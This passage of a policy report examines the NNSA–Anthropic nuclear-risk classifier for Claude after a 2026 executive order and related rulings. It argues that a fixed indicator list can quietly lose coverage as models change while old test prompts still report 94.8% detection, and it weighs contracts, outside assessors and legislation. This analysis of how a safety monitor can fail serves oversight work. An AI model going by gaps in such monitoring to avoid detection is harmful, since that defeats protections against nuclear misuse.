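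The result seems fairly favourable for NNSA. The surviving designation covers the Defense Department's supply chain, and NNSA is part of the Energy Department. If MeriTalk is right about the scope of the California ruling, no court-approved restriction now stops NNSA from testing Claude. This is an inference from lawyers' and reporters' summaries. The laboratories would still have to keep Claude out of work they do under Defense Department contracts, and the ruling doesn't require NNSA to resume any work.

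No general settlement appears to exist, but parts of the government had gone back to Anthropic before either court ruled:

- In May the White House approved an arrangement to keep supplying Claude to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cites the New York Times.
- In June an official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had jointly tested government systems with Mythos, one of its most capable models. WTOP News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) carries the story.
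- Anthropic regained its status as a federal contractor on 12 June, and in July the Federal Communications Commission restarted a Claude pilot it had cancelled in March, as Poulson, in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, found in contract records.

None of these exceptions mentions NNSA. NSA is a different agency, despite the similar initials, so its arrangement is not evidence that the nuclear work continued.

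### The Genesis Mission and the gap in the record

Anthropic and the Energy Department were expanding their cooperation before the order. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. The partnership covers energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, and could affect all 17 national laboratories. Anthropic would give researchers access to Claude and to engineers who could build tools for them.

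The announcement names the nuclear classifier only among "past projects", next to the rollout at Livermore. None of the three subjects is weapons risk. Much of the text is also tentative, with phrases such as "potential future arrangements", so it is weak evidence of a commitment even for the science. It does show that two months before the order both sides could point to the classifier as a success.

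NNSA still says it wants to work closely with industry. In late June 2026 its head, Brandon Williams, told an Amazon conference that the agency had to be "always keeping pace" with the best commercial tools, FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports. He said the government could no longer set the terms, as it had when it was the leading customer for supercomputers, or take five to seven years to buy something.

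The same day, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process secret nuclear weapons information. The system might make it easier to test commercial models against Restricted Data, but NNSA has not said that it will be used for such tests or that Claude will run there.

As of late November 2026, neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have said publicly whether the agency still tests Claude or has revised the indicators. The last clear statements date from 2025. Anthropic wrote in August that the evaluations were continuing, and in October WIRED quoted the company as saying that NNSA had been testing "successive Claude models" and sending feedback. NNSA probably paused testing in March 2026, because testing Claude counts as using it. It is unclear whether the work resumed after relations improved.

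### What Anthropic can do without NNSA

Anthropic can keep the classifier running without government help if its agreement with NNSA lets it keep the list. Neither side has published those terms. Other parts of the work depend on knowledge that only NNSA and its laboratories have.

| Task | Can Anthropic do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier and review its flags | Yes |
| Correct false flags on harmless conversations | Yes, by reading them |
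| Move the classifier to a newer underlying model | Partly; it can repeat the old test |
| Add indicators for subjects the list omits | Only from open sources |
| Confirm that a change keeps to NNSA's intent | No |
| Test a new Claude model against classified knowledge | No |

Hiring specialists would not fully close this gap, because secrecy law would still bind them. A former weapons designer who knew the list was missing an important subject might be unable to add it without NNSA's approval.

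### How a fixed list ages

Nuclear physics changes slowly, and WIRED noted that the original science is 80 years old. Subjects that mattered in 2025 will still matter in 2035, so the list should not go out of date as quickly as a list of computer viruses. But the list has to work on conversations with a particular kind of model, and these models change every few months.

Since the order, Anthropic has released at least five new models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports improvements in scientific reasoning and long tasks. NNSA developed its indicators after watching how weaker models answered its testers. Users of newer models can hand over a long task with files attached instead of asking a series of questions, and the warning signs in those conversations may look different. If NNSA has not tested the newer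 models, nobody with its knowledge has had the chance to check whether they do.

Users' questions also change. According to Poulson, American forces carried out more than 2,000 strikes on Iran within 96 hours in late February 2026, about when Trump issued his order. The classifier may well have produced another wave of false flags that week, as it had during earlier events in the Middle East. Anthropic could deal with those itself, but when a technical detail spreads from specialist literature to popular websites, its staff may not know whether the detail still marks a question as serious.

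A simple calculation shows why Anthropic might not see the list getting older. Suppose the classifier catches 94.8% of concerning conversations on subjects the list covers, as in the 2025 test, and none on other subjects. Its true detection rate is then

true detection rate = coverage × 94.8%

where coverage is the share of concerning conversations that fall within the list. With full coverage the rate is 94.8%. If coverage slips to 90%, the rate falls to about 85%, and at 80% it falls to about 76%. The old test prompts would still give 94.8% each time, because they contain nothing new.

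The assumption is somewhat pessimistic, because a classifier based on a capable language model may detect a dangerous request that no indicator describes. Anthropic could also write new prompts from open sources to look for gaps, though it would miss any that only NNSA's staff could recognise.

### A voluntary partnership and the alternatives

The main advantage of the voluntary arrangement was speed. NNSA began testing Claude six months before President Biden's memorandum called for such tests, and a working classifier followed within sixteen months of the start of testing. No law required any of this work. Waiting for a statute or an ordinary federal procurement might have taken longer than that.

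The same informality made the work easy to interrupt. No published agreement obliged NNSA to keep testing, update the list or give notice before stopping, or obliged Anthropic to continue. A single social media post about a different department's contract put all of the work under review.

A contract might not have helped much, though. Anthropic had a formal agreement offering Claude to agencies across the government at almost no cost, and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, ended it the day Trump issued his order. The NSA kept its access because it needed Mythos. The Decoder reports that Mythos was the NSA's only short-term option because it could run on the older chips in the agency's classified networks. NNSA has no comparable need for the classifier, since Anthropic is the one that depends on NNSA's knowledge.

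Proposals for a firmer basis come from several sources, and most are not about nuclear weapons. After its February 2026 meeting, the Federation of American Scientists suggested permanent channels between government and AI developers. This comes closest to what the classifier needs, but the suggestion includes no safeguard against a president closing the channels.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes changes to a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary, classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She wants federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, to act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision.

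Her objection also applies to the nuclear project, where NNSA both wrote the list and checked the results. Her remedy would need adapting, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are federally funded research centres with the right expertise but belong to NNSA. An independent assessor would have to come from elsewhere and obtain nuclear clearances. Outside assessors would make the testing more credible, but a president could still order it to stop.

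A programme set up by law would be harder to end. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an AI evaluation programme in the Energy Department and require developers of the most advanced models to take part. Because Congress would have required the programme, a dispute over one company's military contract would be a poor reason to end it. But a legal requirement would also slow the partnership, and companies might share less with a regulator than with a partner. The bill covers model evaluation, so NNSA's help with a company's monitoring would need a separate provision.

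NNSA could protect the part of the work that goes out of date fastest, the indicator list, without waiting for Congress. It could commit to reviewing the list once a year, under an agreement separate from any federal purchase or use of Claude. The agency would send Anthropic a revised list and new test prompts, and Anthropic would send back the scores. Because no official would need to use an Anthropic product, an order like the one of February 2026 would give NNSA little reason to stop.
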